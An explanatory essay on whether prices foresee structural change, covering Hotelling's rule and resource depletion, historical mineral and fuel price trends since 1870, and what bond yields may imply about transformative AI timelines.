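# Do Market Prices Foresee Structural Change? Resource Depletion and AI Timelines

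## What it takes for a price to reveal an expected future

Many prices depend on what buyers and sellers expect to happen later. Investors buy a share for profits that the company has yet to earn, and a copper mine for ore that nobody has dug up. Economists therefore work backwards from prices to expectations, using bonds, options and betting markets to estimate what people expect of inflation, dividends and elections. Those are events on a familiar scale. It is harder to say whether prices would reveal a vast structural shift before it happened. A structural shift is a lasting change in how an economy works, such as the exhaustion of a resource or a jump in the growth rate.

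The older form of the question is about minerals and fuels. The Earth holds a finite stock of copper, coal and oil, and an owner who expects a shortage has a reason to leave some in the ground and sell it later for more. This reduces today's supply and raises today's price, perhaps decades before anyone runs out. Harold Hotelling formalized this reasoning in 1931, arguing that in a competitive market the part of the price above the cost of extraction should rise at the rate of interest. Economists have since looked to mineral prices for warnings of depletion, and some have taken flat or falling prices as reassurance. How far that reassurance is justified depends on how well owners know what remains and how free they are to delay selling.

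The newer form is about artificial intelligence. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on growth or human survival would match or exceed that of the industrial revolution. In an online essay of January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that people who expected it soon would save less, whether they hoped for riches or feared extinction, and so push up long-term interest rates. Because rates were low, they inferred that investors did not expect it soon. Others have looked for similar expectations in the share prices of AI companies and the prices of computer chips. These arguments infer a belief from a price and then the future from that belief, and either inference can be wrong.

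### A price as a discounted payoff

A bond that pays 100 dollars in ten years and nothing before then sells for less than 100 dollars today, because money in hand can earn interest in the meantime. If buyers can get 3% a year elsewhere, they will pay about 74.41 dollars, which would grow to 100 dollars in ten years at that rate. The formula is P = 100 / (1 + y)^10, where P is the price and y is the annual return available elsewhere. Economists call this calculation discounting, and its result the bond's present value.

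The formula can also be solved for y when the price is known. If the bond trades at 74.41 dollars, y is 3%. That is the bond's yield, the annual return from buying it today and holding it until the borrower repays. Price and yield move in opposite directions, so if the price drops to 61.39 dollars, the yield rises to 5%.

Most assets have uncertain payoffs. Their price depends on the probability-weighted average of those payoffs, and also on when the money arrives and how badly people will need it. Suppose an insurance policy pays 300,000 dollars after an earthquake that has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year. The average payout is 300 dollars a year, but a homeowner may gladly pay 500, and an insurer who would have to compensate a whole city at once may refuse to sell for less. An observer who treated the 500-dollar price as a direct measure of probability would put the chance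 of the earthquake at one in 600.

Financial economists combine time and need in one quantity, the stochastic discount factor, which measures what a dollar in a given future circumstance is worth today. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, write the price of any asset as the expected value of its payoff multiplied by this factor. They therefore study government bonds rather than shares. A safe bond pays the same amount whatever happens, so only a change in the discount factor can move its price. A share price can also move because investors expect different profits, and the price alone does not separate the two causes.

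Lenders care about what the repaid money will buy, so the rate that matters to them is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. For example, a bond that yields 3% when investors expect 2% inflation has a real yield of about 1% (Robertson 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). Nobody can observe expected inflation directly, so many economists prefer to measure real rates with TIPS (Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities), US government bonds whose payments follow consumer prices. If prices rise by 30% over the life of a 100-dollar TIPS bond, the Treasury repays 130 dollars. If prices fall, the holder still gets the original 100, according to the notes to FRED's *10-Year 0-1/8% Treasury Inflation-Indexed Note, Due 7/15/2026*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

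Officials estimate real yields for fixed terms of five to 30 years from market quotations for recently auctioned TIPS, using the method described in the U.S. Treasury's *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026). These yields are an imperfect measure because investors also want compensation for risk and for the difficulty of selling in a thin market, a caveat that Chow and colleagues attach to their own figures.

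The case for taking any of these prices seriously rests on the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect available information. Traders who learn that a bond is too cheap buy it, raising its price until it is no longer a bargain. Nobody should therefore expect to profit systematically from public information. Chow and colleagues, who defend the hypothesis, grant that the current price is almost certainly wrong and claim only that nobody can tell whether it is too high or too low.

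The hypothesis is also hard to test. Eugene Fama pointed out in 1970 that a researcher cannot call a price wrong without a model of the right price, so any test of the hypothesis also tests the model. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem, and it applies to AI. Someone who finds today's interest rates too low for transformative AI to be arriving soon may have found a mistake in the market or in the theory of interest rates.

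### Response, belief and prediction

Discussions of market forecasts often fail to distinguish three claims: that a price responds to news, that it reveals what traders believe, and that it predicts what happens. Suppose forecasters warn of frost in an orange-growing region, and within the hour the price of orange juice for spring delivery rises by 10%. The price has responded to the news, but to work out from the rise how much fruit traders expect to lose, an observer also needs to know how much juice is in warehouses and how readily shoppers switch to apple juice. And if the frost misses the groves, the price was a poor prediction even though the traders' belief was reasonable.

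Research on AI and bonds has made the most progress on the claim about response. Andrews and Farboodi examined US Treasury yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by an average of more than ten basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) at some maturities. It is much less clear what investors came to believe. The fall is consistent with investors expecting slower consumption growth, a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction, or rapid growth whose gains go mainly to wealthy savers. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but acknowledge that their data cannot be used to distinguish among these explanations.

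It is even harder to tell whether a market's belief is a good prediction when the event is unique. Researchers can check orange juice prices against decades of winter weather, but they have no comparable record for transitions on the scale of the industrial revolution. If bond prices implied a 10% chance of such a transition by some date and it happened, that alone would not prove the prices wrong, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen.

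### Four conditions

An observer can use a price to infer what traders expect only if the expected change would move the price in a known direction, traders are informed about the change, they can act on what they know, and the observer can separate its effect from other influences on the price. If any of these conditions fails, the price can stay still or move the wrong way even as a large change approaches.

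Suppose a town learns that a railway station will open at the end of a quiet street. Commuters will pay more for the houses there, and people who want quiet will pay less. If prices on the street do not change, buyers may have missed the news, or the two effects may have cancelled out. An observer who does not know which way the news should move prices cannot tell which happened. Economists disagree about which way AI should move interest rates. Chow and colleagues expect its approach to raise them, whereas Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built a model in which growth accelerates and the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

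Houses built over an old chemical dump sell for as much as neighbouring houses as long as nobody has tested the soil. The price doesn't reflect the contamination because neither buyers nor sellers know about it. For a price to reveal an expected future, traders don't have to be right, but they must have evidence that bears on the coming change and have thought about it.

For a price to reflect what people know, they also have to trade on it. A woman who is sure that houses in her town cost twice what they should can refuse to buy one, but she cannot easily sell one short, which would mean borrowing it, selling it and buying it back after prices fall. House prices there will therefore reflect the views of the optimists. Bond traders can sell short, but a bet on a distant change may lose money for years before it pays. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that a bet on AI catastrophe might never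 pay if extinction came before yields rose.

A price can reveal an expectation only if the expectation's effect can be separated from other influences. Suppose an ice-cream van raises its prices in July during a heatwave, a milk shortage and a nearby music festival, any one of which would be reason enough. A customer can't tell from the price how hot people expect August to be, unless they can compare it with the price at another van that had the heat without the festival.

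Bond yields in 2026 pose the same problem. The ten-year TIPS yield rose from 2.18% in June to 2.78% in October (FRED, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026) and was 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). It was 1.6% at the end of 2022, when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish were making their case. An investor who believed their argument might conclude that the market has begun to expect transformative AI.

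Many other things could also explain the rise in yields. Robertson reported that by mid-August 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds that year, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, and that buyers wanted higher returns. The US government was borrowing about 6% of GDP. Growth was strong, and investors expected central banks to raise rates. In *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, Yasmin (2026) quotes Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank, who thinks rising yields may partly reflect hopes of an AI productivity boom.

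Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, argues that government debt drives long-term yields instead. The paper cites a week in early November when investors sold AI shares over worries about tighter rules for data centres, while those yields hardly moved. That is decent evidence against the idea that AI companies' borrowing drives yields. It is weaker evidence against expected growth as the cause, since trouble with building permits can slow construction next year without changing what investors expect of the 2040s.

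Every price in the sections that follow, from copper and oil to Treasury bonds and computer chips, has to meet the same four conditions.

### What counts as transformative AI, and when

Economists who look for signs of transformative AI in prices define it differently, but most start from Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky also gave three more concrete tests, any one of which is enough. AI would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drove such a transition. It would also qualify if it could perform, unaided and at similar cost, the jobs that accounted for most full-time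 employment or over half of all wages in 2016. The third test is met by surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-centred technology powerful enough to drive such a transition itself.

Readers tended to underestimate how much change Karnofsky's threshold for transformative AI requires. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history and found that they changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) places AI's effects on organisations, and even the spread of mass surveillance, far below the threshold.

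A model needs a precise definition of transformative AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, count aligned AI, which pursues goals that match human values, as transformative if it makes world output grow by more than 30% a year. They define unaligned AI as technology that causes human extinction. An economy that grows by 30% a year doubles in under three years, compared with 35 years at 2%. Maresca's threshold is the automation of most human labour, and growth in that model rises from 2% to 11%, well below the 30% that Chow and colleagues require.

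*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines transformative AI as machines that do every economically valuable task better than humans. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, keeps Karnofsky's wording but requires the transition to take much less time than the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Andrews and Farboodi require only a large and sustained effect on living standards, through consumption or the risk of extinction. The choice of definition affects how to interpret a bond yield, because a yield too low for 30% growth may be compatible with 5% growth.

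An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which transformative AI arrives. People often shorten it to a single year, which loses most of the information. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 forecast, which compares the computing power of machines with that of the human brain, had a median of 2050. Chow and colleagues report that it also put a 10% probability on arrival before 2030 and 20% on arrival after 2100. Two years later Cotra moved the median to 2040. The spread of the distribution determines which prices could reflect the forecast. A ten-year bond bought in 2020 matures in 2030, so only the earliest 10% of Cotra's original distribution was directly relevant to its price. For a 30-year bond, which matures in 2050, the earliest half was relevant.

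## What a resource's price should do before it runs out

An owner of oil in the ground can sell it now and invest the money, or leave it there and sell it later. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Optimal Extraction of Exhaustible Resources* (2014) gives an example in which a barrel sells for 100 dollars today, owners expect a price of 110 dollars next year, and a bond pays 5%. An owner who sells now and buys the bond will have 105 dollars per barrel in a year, so waiting is more profitable. As owners hold oil back for this reason, today's price rises until selling and waiting are equally profitable. If the expected price stays at 110 dollars, that happens when today's price is about 105 dollars.

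This example leaves out the cost of extraction. What an owner keeps is the price minus that cost, and economists call the difference the scarcity rent. (They also call it the net price or the user cost.) Hotelling's rule, that this rent rises at the rate of interest, can then be written as

P(next year) − C = (1 + r) × (P(this year) − C)

Here P is the price, C the cost of extracting one unit, assumed constant for now, and r the interest rate. If owners expected the rent to grow more slowly than r, they would all sell immediately and put the money in bonds. If they expected it to grow faster, nobody would sell.

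*Natural resource economics under the rule of Hotelling* (Gaudet, 2007) explains the rule by comparing oil with other assets. A machine earns its owner a return by making things, and a share may pay dividends. Oil left in the ground produces nothing, so the owner's entire return has to come from a rise in its value, and that return has to match what a bond would pay.

The market price grows more slowly than the rent because part of the price covers the cost of extraction. Its growth rate is r × (1 − C/P). If the interest rate is 10% and extraction accounts for three quarters of the price, the price rises by only 2.5% a year.

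### How faint the warning is

Hotelling's rule gives how fast the rent grows, but not its starting level. To find that level, economists work backwards from the date of exhaustion. They usually assume a backstop, which is a substitute available without limit at a known, higher cost. A synthetic fuel might be the backstop for oil.

In the main example in *On The Portents of Peak Oil (And Other Indicators of Resource Scarcity)* (Smith, 2010), the ground holds 4,000 units of the resource, extraction costs 20 dollars a unit, the backstop costs 100 dollars and the discount rate is 10%. Demand grows by 1.5% a year at any given price, and a 1% rise in price reduces it by 0.35%.

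The price has to reach 100 dollars just as the last unit is sold. If the resource ran out while the price was still 80, buyers would switch to the backstop and the price would jump to 100. Owners who foresaw this would hold some back to sell after the jump. If the price reached 100 with plenty left in the ground, it could not rise further, and the remaining owners would wish they had sold earlier. Only one starting price avoids both outcomes. In Smith's example it is 26.61 dollars, and the resource lasts a little over 26 years.

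The rent on the last unit is 80 dollars, the difference between the backstop's price and the extraction cost. Discounted at 10% a year over 26 years, it is worth about 6.60 dollars today, just as a bond that pays 80 dollars on that date would be. For exhaustion in T years, with B standing for the cost of the backstop, the formula is

P(today) = C + (B − C) / (1 + r)^T

Rent makes up only a quarter of Smith's starting price. The table applies the same formula to other exhaustion dates, keeping the costs and the discount rate unchanged.

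| Years until exhaustion | Rent today | Price today |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.01 | $20.01 |
| 50 | $0.68 | $20.68 |
| about 26 | $6.61 | $26.61 |
| 15 | $19.15 | $39.15 |
| 5 | $49.67 | $69.67 |

If geologists discovered that the resource would last 50 years instead of 100, its price should rise by 67 cents, or about 3%. Mineral prices often move by more than that in a month. If they discovered it would last 15 years instead of 26, the price should rise by almost half. So even if every owner were perfectly informed, the price would give little warning of depletion until it was a couple of decades away.

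How early the price shows that a resource is running out depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3% instead of 10%, the price with 50 years to go would be 38.25 dollars, noticeably above the extraction cost. The warning comes much later when owners demand high returns, perhaps because their business is risky.

### Trends and jumps

Ten years into Smith's example, the price is about 37 dollars, 40% higher than at the start, even though no new information has arrived. Everyone knew from the first day that the price would rise this much, just as someone who buys a ten-year bond for 74.41 dollars knows it will be worth 100 dollars at the end.

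The price can rise this way without anyone having made a mistake. Hotelling was answering the American conservation movement, which held that private owners would use up minerals too fast. He argued that a competitive market would deplete them at the best rate for society. According to *On the empirical significance of the Hotelling rule* (2009), this holds only if society discounts the future at the market interest rate and there are no market failures, such as pollution or insecure ownership. Smith adds that a society on this path need not become poorer, provided it invests in other kinds of capital to replace what it extracts.

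If owners instead learn that a quarter of the resource does not exist, the starting price in Smith's model jumps from 26.61 to 30.64 dollars and then climbs along a steeper path. The jump is only 15%, and output falls by only 5%, because owners put off most of the adjustment. Smith therefore doubts that suspicions about Saudi Arabia's oil reserves caused the price spike of 2008, though a short-run reaction could be sharper because drivers and producers need time to adjust.

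An observer who wants to learn about scarcity from prices should therefore look for departures from the expected rise. Brown and Field (1978), in *Implications of Alternative Measures of Natural Resource Scarcity*, argued that the usual measures of scarcity were deficient. Smith adopts their minimum requirement that a measure rise whenever a change increases actual or expected demand relative to supply. Brown and Field also wanted the measure to show which change was responsible.

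Several studies had found that prices or rents could fall as a resource was used up. Smith thinks many economists misread these studies as showing that prices and rents were bad measures of scarcity. The studies describe movement along a path that everyone expected. A measure can fall along such a path and still pass Brown and Field's test, as long as it jumps up when part of the stock unexpectedly disappears.

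In practice, a jump is hard to tell from a trend. An observer would need to know the expected path in advance, and news about demand, deposits and technology keeps changing that path. The recorded price is therefore made up of short pieces of many paths.

### What bends the path

In Smith's example, extraction costs are constant, the stock is fixed and no seller can influence the price. Real mineral markets differ on each of these points, and each difference makes depletion harder to see in the price.

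**Extraction can become more expensive as the best deposits run out.** Suppose one oil field costs 20 dollars a barrel to extract and another costs 50, and the backstop again costs 100 dollars. Producers empty the cheap field first. If the expensive one then lasts ten years, its rent must start at about 19 dollars a barrel to reach 50 by the end, so the price at the changeover is about 69 dollars. The cheap field's owners therefore earn a rent of about 49 dollars a barrel on its last day, and the expensive field's owners earn about 19 the next day. The industry's rent per barrel drops at the changeover even though the price rises smoothly throughout.

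The same thing can happen gradually within a single field, where each barrel extracted makes the next one harder to reach. Gaudet explains that leaving a barrel in the ground then also keeps future extraction costs down. Owners therefore accept a rent that grows at less than the rate of interest.

**Technology can make extraction cheaper.** Slade (1982), in *Trends in Nonrenewable Natural-Resource Commodity Prices*, built a model to explain why mineral prices had fallen for long periods although theory predicted a rise. In this model, better technology lowers the price each year by reducing the extraction cost, and the rent raises it by an amount equal to the interest rate times the rent. Moving to poorer ore also raises costs, but it slows the growth of the rent by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the price change.

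Suppose a metal sells for 100 dollars, of which 90 is extraction cost and 10 is rent. Technology cuts the cost by 2% a year and the interest rate is 4%. In the first year the cost falls by 1.80 dollars and the rent rises by 40 cents, so the price falls by 1.40. Each year after that, the cost falls by less and the rent rises by more. The price therefore follows a U-shaped path, falling for about 26 years to 81 dollars, then rising back to 100 dollars 48 years from the start. During those first 26 years an observer would see the metal getting cheaper, even though it was being used up on schedule and its rent was rising every year.

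Slade illustrates this with copper. Between 1900 and the 1970s the average grade of copper ore mined in the United States fell from about 5% to 0.7%, but the real price kept falling until about 1940. Large earth-moving machines had made it possible to strip-mine very poor ore, and a new process, froth flotation, had made it cheap to concentrate. By 1940 the industry had finished adopting these methods, and Slade argues that from then on the declining grade mattered more.

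This mechanism can't keep a price down forever. Gaudet points out that as the cost becomes a smaller share of the price, growth in the rent must eventually push the price up. A century-long fall in price would need some other explanation, or a very distant exhaustion date.

**Exploration can add to the stock.** In *Optimal exploration and production of a nonrenewable resource*, Pindyck rejected the idea of a fixed stock because a higher price makes more deposits worth working. In his model, companies explore while finds are easy and slow down as the finds get smaller, which again can produce a U-shaped price path.

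*Costly Exploration, Stochastic Discoveries, and the Effect on Proven Reserve* (Ekeland, Schlenker and colleagues, 2021) models deposits as scattered at random through unexplored land that costs money to explore. It is best to put off exploring until known reserves have fallen to a critical level. Until then, the price rises at the rate of interest, as Hotelling said, because the model has no extraction cost and the price is all rent. A new find usually makes the price drop before it starts climbing again, which produces a sawtooth pattern. If explorers reach the end of the land and find nothing, the price jumps, and there are no more drops.

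On average the price still rises at the rate of interest, but that average includes the rare disaster in which the land left to explore runs out. Suppose the price is 100 dollars and the interest rate is 5%. Each year there is a 95% chance that explorers will find enough to keep the price at 100 dollars, and a 5% chance that they will find nothing more and the price will double. The expected price next year is 105 dollars, as the rule requires. But there is about a 60% chance that the price will not rise for ten years. Someone looking back over those years might decide that Hotelling was wrong, or that the resource was not scarce, even though owners had judged the risk correctly.

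Ekeland and colleagues also find that known reserves tend to grow as the unexplored land shrinks, because holding a larger stock becomes worthwhile. So reserves can rise while the resource becomes scarcer, even though people often take rising reserves as a sign of plenty.

**A few sellers may control the market.** A monopolist who sells one more barrel lowers the price of all the others, so the revenue from that barrel is less than its price. According to Gaudet, the monopolist's profit on the last barrel must grow at the rate of interest. As a result, the price starts higher than in a competitive market and rises more slowly, and the resource usually lasts longer. Suppose extraction costs 40% of the price, the interest rate is 10%, and an extra barrel brings the monopolist half its price in revenue. The price will be rising by 2% a year, compared with 6% in a competitive market with the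 same costs. It rises even more slowly if substitutes make buyers more willing to switch. A high price may therefore be due to sellers' market power, and a resource with a flat price isn't necessarily abundant.

Metals are also unusual in that people can keep using them after they are mined, so copper in wires and pipes competes with copper from the mine. Gaudet describes a case in which demand is steady and the metal never wears out. The growing stock above ground pushes the metal's price down year after year, while the rent on what remains in the ground rises at the rate of interest.

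### Four unreliable indicators

Smith argues that the jumps would not be a reliable guide even if an observer could filter out all these trends. Smith applies Brown and Field's minimum test to the three traditional measures of scarcity (extraction cost, rent and price) and to a fourth, the date of peak production, which has had more public attention.

The idea of peak oil comes from M. King Hubbert, who predicted in 1956 that American oil production would follow a bell-shaped curve and peak around 1970. It did, although peak output was more than a third higher than Hubbert had forecast. Hubbert's curve leaves out prices, but production also peaks in Hotelling's model, where prices determine how much people buy. Smith therefore asks whether an earlier peak at least indicates greater scarcity.

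The table shows how the start of Smith's example changes when one assumption changes. The rent is the starting price minus the starting extraction cost, and the last column gives the share of the resource producers have used up when output peaks.

| Change | Scarcity | Starting price | Starting rent | Used up at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $26.61 | $6.61 | 36% |
| Demand grows by 2.75% a year, not 1.5% | More | $28.50 | $8.50 | 100% |
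| Demand grows by 0.5% a year | Less | $25.10 | $5.10 | 0% |
| Demand drops by 25% at once | Less | $23.76 | $3.76 | 48% |
| The stock is 25% smaller | More | $30.64 | $10.64 | 21% |
| Extraction cost drops to $15 | Less | $22.42 | $7.42 | 21% |
| Extraction cost falls by 3% a year | Less | $27.72 | $7.72 | 40% |

The timing of peak output is a very poor guide to depletion because the peak comes earlier both when the stock is smaller and when demand grows more slowly, even though slower demand growth makes the stock last longer. Growing demand raises output by 1.5% a year, while each 1% rise in price reduces it by 0.35%. Output peaks when these effects balance, which happens after about nine and a half years, when the price is growing by about 4.3% a year. A smaller stock or cheaper extraction brings the peak forward because the price reaches that growth rate sooner. If demand grows fast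 enough, the rising price never fully offsets it, and output rises until the resource runs out.

Extraction cost gives no false alarms in the table, but it misses most of the changes. It stays at 20 dollars whether demand surges, demand collapses or a quarter of the resource disappears. Krautkraemer (2005), in *Economics of Natural Resource Scarcity*, argues more generally that extraction cost reflects only supply and only the present. If demand grows faster than costs fall, a resource can become scarcer even as its extraction cost falls.

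Some economists prefer rent because it reflects expectations about the future. It responds correctly to every change in demand and to the loss of the stock. But it also rises when extraction becomes cheaper, since a barrel that costs less to lift is worth more in the ground. An observer who saw only the rise in rent from 6.61 to 7.72 dollars could not tell whether the industry had found a better drill or lost part of its reserves.

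The price moves in the right direction in five of the table's six cases, a better record than one would expect from Smith's conclusion that the traditional indicators are no more reliable than the peak. The exception is the case where the extraction cost falls by 3% a year. Owners hold back some of their oil because it will be cheaper to extract later, so the price starts 1.11 dollars higher. By the third year it is below its original path, and it stays there for about two decades. The initial rise can fairly be called a false signal, but it is small and temporary.

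The more serious difficulty is that a jump in price has many possible causes. An initial rise of a dollar or two could mean faster growth in demand, a modest loss of reserves or steady progress in technology, which have very different implications for the future. Brown and Field's second wish, for a measure that identifies the cause, cannot be met even for a crop that is replanted every year. If the price of wheat and the amount sold both rise, demand must have increased. But supply may have risen or fallen at the same time, and to find out, an economist needs to know how strongly farmers and shoppers respond to prices. Smith advises anyone who wants to know how scarce a mineral is becoming to study the deposits, the technology and the market directly.

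## What mineral and fuel prices did from 1870 to today

Economists have looked for signs of growing scarcity in mineral and fuel prices going back to 1870. They divide each price by a general price index to get a real price, which rises only if the mineral or fuel becomes more expensive relative to other goods.

### The search for a trend

Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse made the first systematic study, *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), which covers the United States from 1870 to 1957. Over that period the population quadrupled, total output grew twentyfold and the use of minerals grew fortyfold. Despite this heavy use, real mineral prices had no rising trend, as John Livernois recounts in *On the empirical significance of the Hotelling rule*.

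Barnett and Morse paid even more attention to costs. Krautkraemer reports that producing a unit of minerals took 78% less labour and capital in 1957 than in the late nineteenth century, compared with a 50% reduction outside the extractive industries. Timber was the exception, with each saw log taking about 50% more labour. The figures overstate mining's progress somewhat because they leave out energy, and mining companies were replacing workers with fuel-burning machines.

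A trend line through a century of prices means little if the slope keeps changing. V. Kerry Smith (1979), not the Smith whose model of peak oil appears above, tested in *Natural Resource Scarcity* whether the slopes of four price indices stayed constant between 1900 and 1973, and found that they did not. The index for minerals fell in the early decades and then levelled off. He concluded that nobody could judge scarcity from such indices without studying each mineral separately.

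Slade did so in 1982, using prices from 1870 to 1978 for aluminium, copper, iron, lead, nickel, silver, tin, zinc, coal, natural gas and petroleum. Straight trend lines gave no clear answer, since some sloped up and others down. But Slade's theory of improving technology and worsening ore predicted a U-shape, so Slade also fitted the curve

P = a + b × t + c × t²

where t is the year. If b is negative and c is positive, the price falls at first and rises later. All eleven commodities had this pattern, and the upward bend was statistically significant for every one except lead. The fitted curves reach their lowest points in about the 1890s for tin, the 1930s for copper and the 1960s for aluminium. Since every price had passed its minimum, Slade concluded that these minerals and fuels were becoming scarce.

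Many people would have agreed in 1982, after a decade of oil shocks. The real prices that Krautkraemer compiled show what happened next.

| Commodity | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 100 | 91 | 83 | 67 | 62 |
| Copper | 100 | 172 | 93 | 81 | 75 |
| Nickel | 100 | 144 | 115 | 112 | 88 |
| Silver | 100 | 160 | 648 | 109 | 99 |
| Tin | 100 | 138 | 220 | 57 | 49 |
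| Petroleum (1970 = 100) | – | 100 | 320 | 187 | 117 |

By 1995 all five metals were cheaper than in 1960, and oil had lost almost all of its gains. Slade (1992), in *Do Markets Underprice Natural-Resource Commodities?*, re-examined the evidence and found that large falls had followed the large rises, with little sign of a lasting trend.

### Whether a trend can be trusted

Slade's curves fitted past prices well but soon failed to predict new ones. Economists spent the next two decades asking whether that failure could have been foreseen, and the answer depends on how prices behave after a shock.

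Suppose a strike pushes copper 20 dollars above its trend. If half of any gap closes each year, the price will be 10 dollars above trend after one year, 5 after two and about two cents after ten. Because the price keeps returning to the trend, a forecaster can reasonably fit a line to a long record and extend it. If instead the gap never closes, the price stays 20 dollars higher until another shock moves it, and nothing pulls it back to the old line.

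Both cases fit the formula

gap(this year) = β × gap(last year) + new shock

with β equal to 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. When β is 1, statisticians say that the series has a unit root.

Prices with a unit root wander, and the wandering can look much like a trend. Someone who tosses a coin a hundred times, stepping up for heads and down for tails, will typically end about eight steps from where they started, and their path may well include a long fall and a long rise that together resemble a U. Slade's curve could fit that path reasonably well, but it would not help predict the next toss. Anyone who reads an upturn in prices as a sign of scarcity therefore first needs evidence that the price does not move this way.

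Berck and Roberts (1995), in *Natural resource prices*, tested most of Slade's commodities and concluded that their prices had unit roots. Their models that assumed a stable trend strongly predicted rising prices, while those that assumed a unit root gave only weak grounds for expecting a rise. Slade's forecast therefore depended mainly on the assumption of a stable trend, which these tests did not support.

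These tests are open to doubt, however. They assume a unit root and reject it only if the data make it implausible, so they tend not to reject it when the record is short or noisy. A single abrupt, lasting change, such as a war permanently raising the price of lead, can also make a test wrongly indicate that no shock ever fades.

Ahrens and Sharma (1997), in *Trends in Natural Resource Commodity Prices*, tested the prices of all eleven commodities from 1870 to 1990, allowing for one such break in 1929, 1939 or 1945. They found that six prices kept returning to a fixed trend and the other five did not.

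Lee, List and Strazicich (2006), in *Non-renewable resource prices*, used the same data and allowed two breaks in each series, at the dates that fitted best. They rejected the unit root for eight of the eleven prices at the 5% significance level and for all eleven at the 10% level. Most of the breaks fell near the world wars, the Great Depression or the energy crisis of the early 1970s. Others had more local causes. Coal's trend broke in 1902, when 150,000 American miners went on strike for more than five months.

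This result restores the idea of a trend, but the trends are of little use as a warning because they hold only between breaks. An investor in 1925 had no way to know that the Depression would end the current trend. Seven of the eleven prices were on a falling trend when the data stopped in 1990, but several had jumped up or down at the breaks, so Livernois draws no general conclusion about whether prices were rising or falling. Lee and colleagues also used data up to 1990 to forecast metal prices from 1991 to 2002. Models with a stable trend and breaks were the most accurate for about half of the eight metals. *The Dynamic Properties of Natural Resource Prices* finds that results also change with the years included and recommends judging each commodity individually.

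### Which inflation index to use

All these studies had to adjust for inflation, and a small error in the adjustment grows large over a century. Standard price indices tend to overstate inflation because they add new products late, don't fully account for shoppers switching to cheaper goods, and miss improvements in quality. For example, a 1990 car cost much more than a 1930 car but was also much better, and an index that ignores the improvement counts the whole price increase as inflation.

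If a price index overstates inflation by one percentage point a year, the error compounds to a factor of about 3.6 over 130 years. A metal whose real price seemed to have halved would in fact have become 80% more expensive. In 2006, Peter Svedberg and John Tilton tested the effect of this kind of bias on copper prices from 1870 to 2000. Copper's real price fell when they used the usual indices. Livernois reports that it had a statistically significant rising trend after they corrected for the estimated bias.

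The correction weakens the claim that a century of data shows minerals becoming steadily cheaper, but it does not show that copper was running out. It makes every good look more expensive relative to the old figures, so copper could still have become cheaper compared with cars or bread. Bahram Moazzami and F. J. Anderson found a different problem with the adjustment. Most resource prices take time to catch up with general inflation, and when Moazzami and Anderson allowed for this delay, Slade's U-shapes reappeared in most of the series.

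### The boom of 2001 to 2007 and its aftermath

Prices drifted down through the 1990s and then surged. Livernois calculates that between 2001 and 2007 the real price of copper rose by 26% a year, nickel by 36%, lead by 32% and crude oil by 16%. The real price of copper quadrupled over those six years.

Hotelling's rule cannot explain this steady climb. Even if a metal costs nothing to extract, its price should rise only at the rate of interest, and no safe bond paid close to 26%. News of an unexpected shortage could have caused the climb, since such news makes prices jump. But if the world had permanently lost much of its copper, the price should have stayed on a higher path.

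*The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) attributes the boom to China's rapid industrialisation and the growth of its cities. The 2008 financial crisis interrupted it. The IMF's *Global Price Index of All Commodities* (2025), which does not adjust for inflation, stood at 66 in 2003, 163 in 2008, 116 in 2009 and 182 in 2011.

The economist David Jacks has perhaps the broadest long-run record, covering 42 commodities that include farm products as well as minerals and fuels. *From boom to bust* (Jacks 2024) identifies three complete cycles in which prices stayed above their long-run trend for years. The latest began in 1996, peaked in 2010 and was near its trough in 2023. Across these cycles, real prices rose by 41% between 1900 and 2023, or 0.28% a year. This is weak evidence of growing scarcity, because the annual rise is less than a third of the bias in the example above,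 so a modest change to the inflation index could erase or double it.

In *The Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis*, Harvey, Kellard and colleagues studied 25 commodities over four centuries and found that 11 had falling price trends for all or part of the period. Jacks's index was lower in 2024 than in 1980, despite the jump after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Of the metals Kirchner compared, only copper and chromium cost more in real terms in 2024 than in 1980.

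### Tests of the rent itself

A market price includes extraction costs, which can hide a growing rent. Some economists have therefore tested Hotelling's rule more directly.

In *Hotelling's Rule Repealed?*, Schmidt (1988) tested whether the prices of copper, iron, lead, zinc and oil grew faster when interest rates were higher. In data from 1870 to 1986, the estimated effect went in the opposite direction. But random price movements were so large that the data were compatible with a wide range of effects, including the theory's prediction that price growth rises by one percentage point for each extra point of interest.

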